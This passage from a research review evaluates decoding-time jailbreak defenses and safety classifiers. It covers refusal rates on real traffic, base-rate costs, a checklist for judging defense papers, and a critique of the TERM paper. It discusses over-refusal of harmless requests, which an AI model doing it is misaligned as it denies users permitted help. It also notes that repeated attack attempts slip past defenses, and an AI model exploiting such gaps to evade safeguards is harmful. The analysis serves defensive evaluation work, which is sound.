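| Additional harmless requests refused | 786 | 906 |
| Break-even number of sensitive requests per attack | 10.6 | 1.4 |

These counts are rough. With ROSE, the model refused 22 more of the 550 test prompts than without it, and sampling error alone means the 786 could be anywhere from about 150 to 1,400. Real sensitive requests may also be less likely to trigger a refusal than prompts that researchers wrote to trigger one.

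A defense that blocks most attempts can still let through an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, as it roughly does with ROSE, someone who tried five different attacks would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through at least once.

The calculation also leaves out the 979,000 ordinary requests. A judge preferred ROSE's answers to the undefended model's in only 2.8% of comparisons on ordinary instructions. If that rate held for this service, the defense would make about 950,000 answers worse, and the 786 extra refusals would hardly matter. A base-rate calculation therefore needs a quality figure as well as a refusal rate.

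### Test sets and real traffic

Few papers measure refusals on real traffic, because few researchers have access to it. Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models placed around the main model. One reads the prompt and another reads the answer as it streams out, and either can block the exchange. They do not change how the main model picks its tokens, so they are not decoding-time defenses in the sense used so far, but their figures allow a comparison between test prompts and real use that is still missing for decoding-time defenses.

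*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that was very hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A smaller version, trained later to block information about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of the paper's test attacks from 86% to under 5% and increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. How often it blocked other requests depended heavily on their topic.

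| Requests | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related user queries from WildChat | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The Claude.ai and WildChat rows count only refusals beyond those the model would have made anyway. In the Claude.ai sample, 0.38% is 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* page describes the increase as not statistically significant. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions, and a student using the system for advanced chemistry would have a much worse experience than the production average implies.

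The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, and they let refusals on OR-Bench rise by up to five points. But refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the compute the system needs. A small probe reads activations that the main model has already computed and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Starting December 1, 2025, the system ran for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of requests.

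The paper's final design refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the researchers' own version of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The introduction compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before, which makes the improvement look almost eightfold. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one (0.036% and 0.038%).

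The paper also gives the final system's compute overhead as 3.5%, but that is a percentage of the older classifiers' overhead, not of the main model's computation. The older classifiers' overhead was 23.7%, so the final system adds roughly 0.8% to the main model's computation, which is consistent with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* announcement.

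These rates don't apply to a general-purpose safety expert. The newer classifiers look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information, a tiny part of what people ask about, while most decoding-time defenses try to block every kind of harm. The 0.05% also includes any real attempts at misuse, so the refusal rate on harmless requests would be even lower. A small test can't measure a rate that low, because a set of 250 random requests would contain no refusals 88% of the time.

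Researchers without production traffic can use WildChat instead. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted every classifier to refuse 0.1% of it, then compared how many attacks each one missed. A developer could adjust the mixing strength of a decoding-time defense in the same way.

### A checklist

1. Look for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, reported separately from ordinary tasks. Ordinary tasks almost never reveal over-refusal. The paper should also name the exact prompt set and the scoring rule, since phrase matching can more than double a measured rate.
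2. Look for tasks with answers that a program can check. A judge can reward a pleasant style while accuracy falls, as happened when GSM8K and Just-Eval disagreed.
3. Check the age of the models. A newer model may already refuse most attacks, which leaves a defense less to gain while it can still do harm. Among the configurations Mia and colleagues compared, the undefended agent ranked in the top three on both models.
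4. See what the defense had to beat. The comparison should include the undefended model, a simple safety reminder and rivals whose settings the researchers tuned as carefully as their own. On Qwen3.5-4B, the reminder had the best overall score in Mia and colleagues' test.
5. Find out where the settings came from. Settings chosen on the test prompts make the result look better than it will be on new ones. Even Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers on their test set, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair, and they later tested the final system with new human attackers.
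6. Look for attack success and over-refusal at several strengths. With a single setting, a defense may appear better only because the researchers turned it up further. Plotting the whole curve, or comparing defenses at the same refusal rate, removes that advantage.
7. Look for refusals, quality and delay on ordinary requests. Most users send those, and short refusals of attacks can make a slow defense look fast.

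If a paper leaves out one of these items, that cost is unknown, not necessarily high. A paper that reports a high cost is more useful than one that omits the figure.

### Checking TERM against the list

Dang and colleagues' November 2026 paper reports more than most. They tested every method on two sets of sensitive but harmless prompts and gave both results. They also tested TERM on nine models beyond the main three and published how it made things worse for individual prompts.

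The TERM paper tested ordinary tasks on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and all 14,042 MMLU questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, a judge slightly preferred TERM's answers on everyday instructions (51.9%), and MMLU accuracy barely moved, but GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Without the GSM8K test, the paper would have shown little or no loss. It tested only TERM and the undefended model on GSM8K, so the results do not show whether a rival defense would have lost less accuracy.

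The baselines are the weakest part of the TERM paper. Its appendix tests many settings for TERM but reports no similar search for the seven rivals. ROSE and Self-CD won under 3% of judged comparisons on all three main models, despite the gains ROSE's developers had reported. Scores that low suggest the settings or the implementation did not suit these models, so TERM's lead over the two is weak evidence that it is better than contrastive decoding at its best. On the nine extra models, TERM is compared only with no defense.

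As discussed earlier, some of TERM's settings may have come from XSTest. The choice of which layer to monitor raises a related problem. Dang and colleagues looked for layers where the attention readings separate harmful requests from GSM8K math problems, and many layers did this very well. When they used general harmless instructions instead of math, the separation was weaker in many layers and in some cases no better than chance. A layer can therefore look excellent at recognizing harm when the test only compares harmful requests with math problems.

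The paper has no full trade-off curves for the rival methods, and one added comparison shows why they would help. On Gemma-2-9B, a steering method called AlphaSteer blocked 99.3% of attacks and refused 20.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while TERM blocked 89.2% and refused 5.2%. TERM scores higher on Dang and colleagues' combined measure, 84.0 to 78.5. By the counting method above, TERM also makes fewer total errors unless attacks outnumber sensitive harmless requests by about three to two, which is unlikely in most services. An operator who worries mainly about rare, very dangerous requests might still prefer AlphaSteer. Without results at other steering strengths, nobody can tell whether AlphaSteer could match TERM's refusal rate and still block more attacks.

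The speed test used only attacks and sensitive prompts, so it did not measure how much TERM delays ordinary requests. There is good evidence that TERM blocks many more attacks on models that resist them poorly, but weaker evidence about what everyday users would lose.

### Why these gaps are common

Researchers have practical reasons for using small models. Many decoding-time defenses need the model's raw probabilities, activations or gradients, which companies with closed models rarely provide in full. That leaves open models, and a university group can only run those that fit on its hardware. Dang and colleagues used a single A100 GPU, and Mia and colleagues had two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Small models are also worth protecting because, as Mia and colleagues point out, they suit local devices and repetitive agent tasks, where a large model would cost too much.

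Tests are short because the number of runs multiplies quickly. Mai and colleagues ran 45 combinations of model and defense on about 4,000 prompts each, three times, which produced around 550,000 answers. They still left out some multi-model defenses for lack of resources and did not time the others precisely.

The slowest defense can take up much of an evaluation's running time. In Mia and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt, took an average of 825 seconds per response. If all 450 XSTest prompts took that long and ran one after another, SmoothLLM alone would take more than four days. Together, all 16 defenses and the undefended model would take about 12 and a half days to run one test on one model, with one setting each.

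Researchers also have fair reasons to test a rival method with its published settings. The method's developers recommended those settings, and using them protects researchers from the charge that they chose settings to make it perform badly. Similarly, Mai and colleagues used publicly released versions of the retrained models so that errors in their own training would not affect the results. But published settings usually come from older models, while the new method's settings fit the models in the test.

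A trade-off curve for only the researchers' own method takes much less computing time than one for every rival. Running all 450 XSTest prompts at five mixing strengths would take about 20 hours at the 32 seconds per response that Mia and colleagues measured for SafeDecoding on Qwen3.5-4B.
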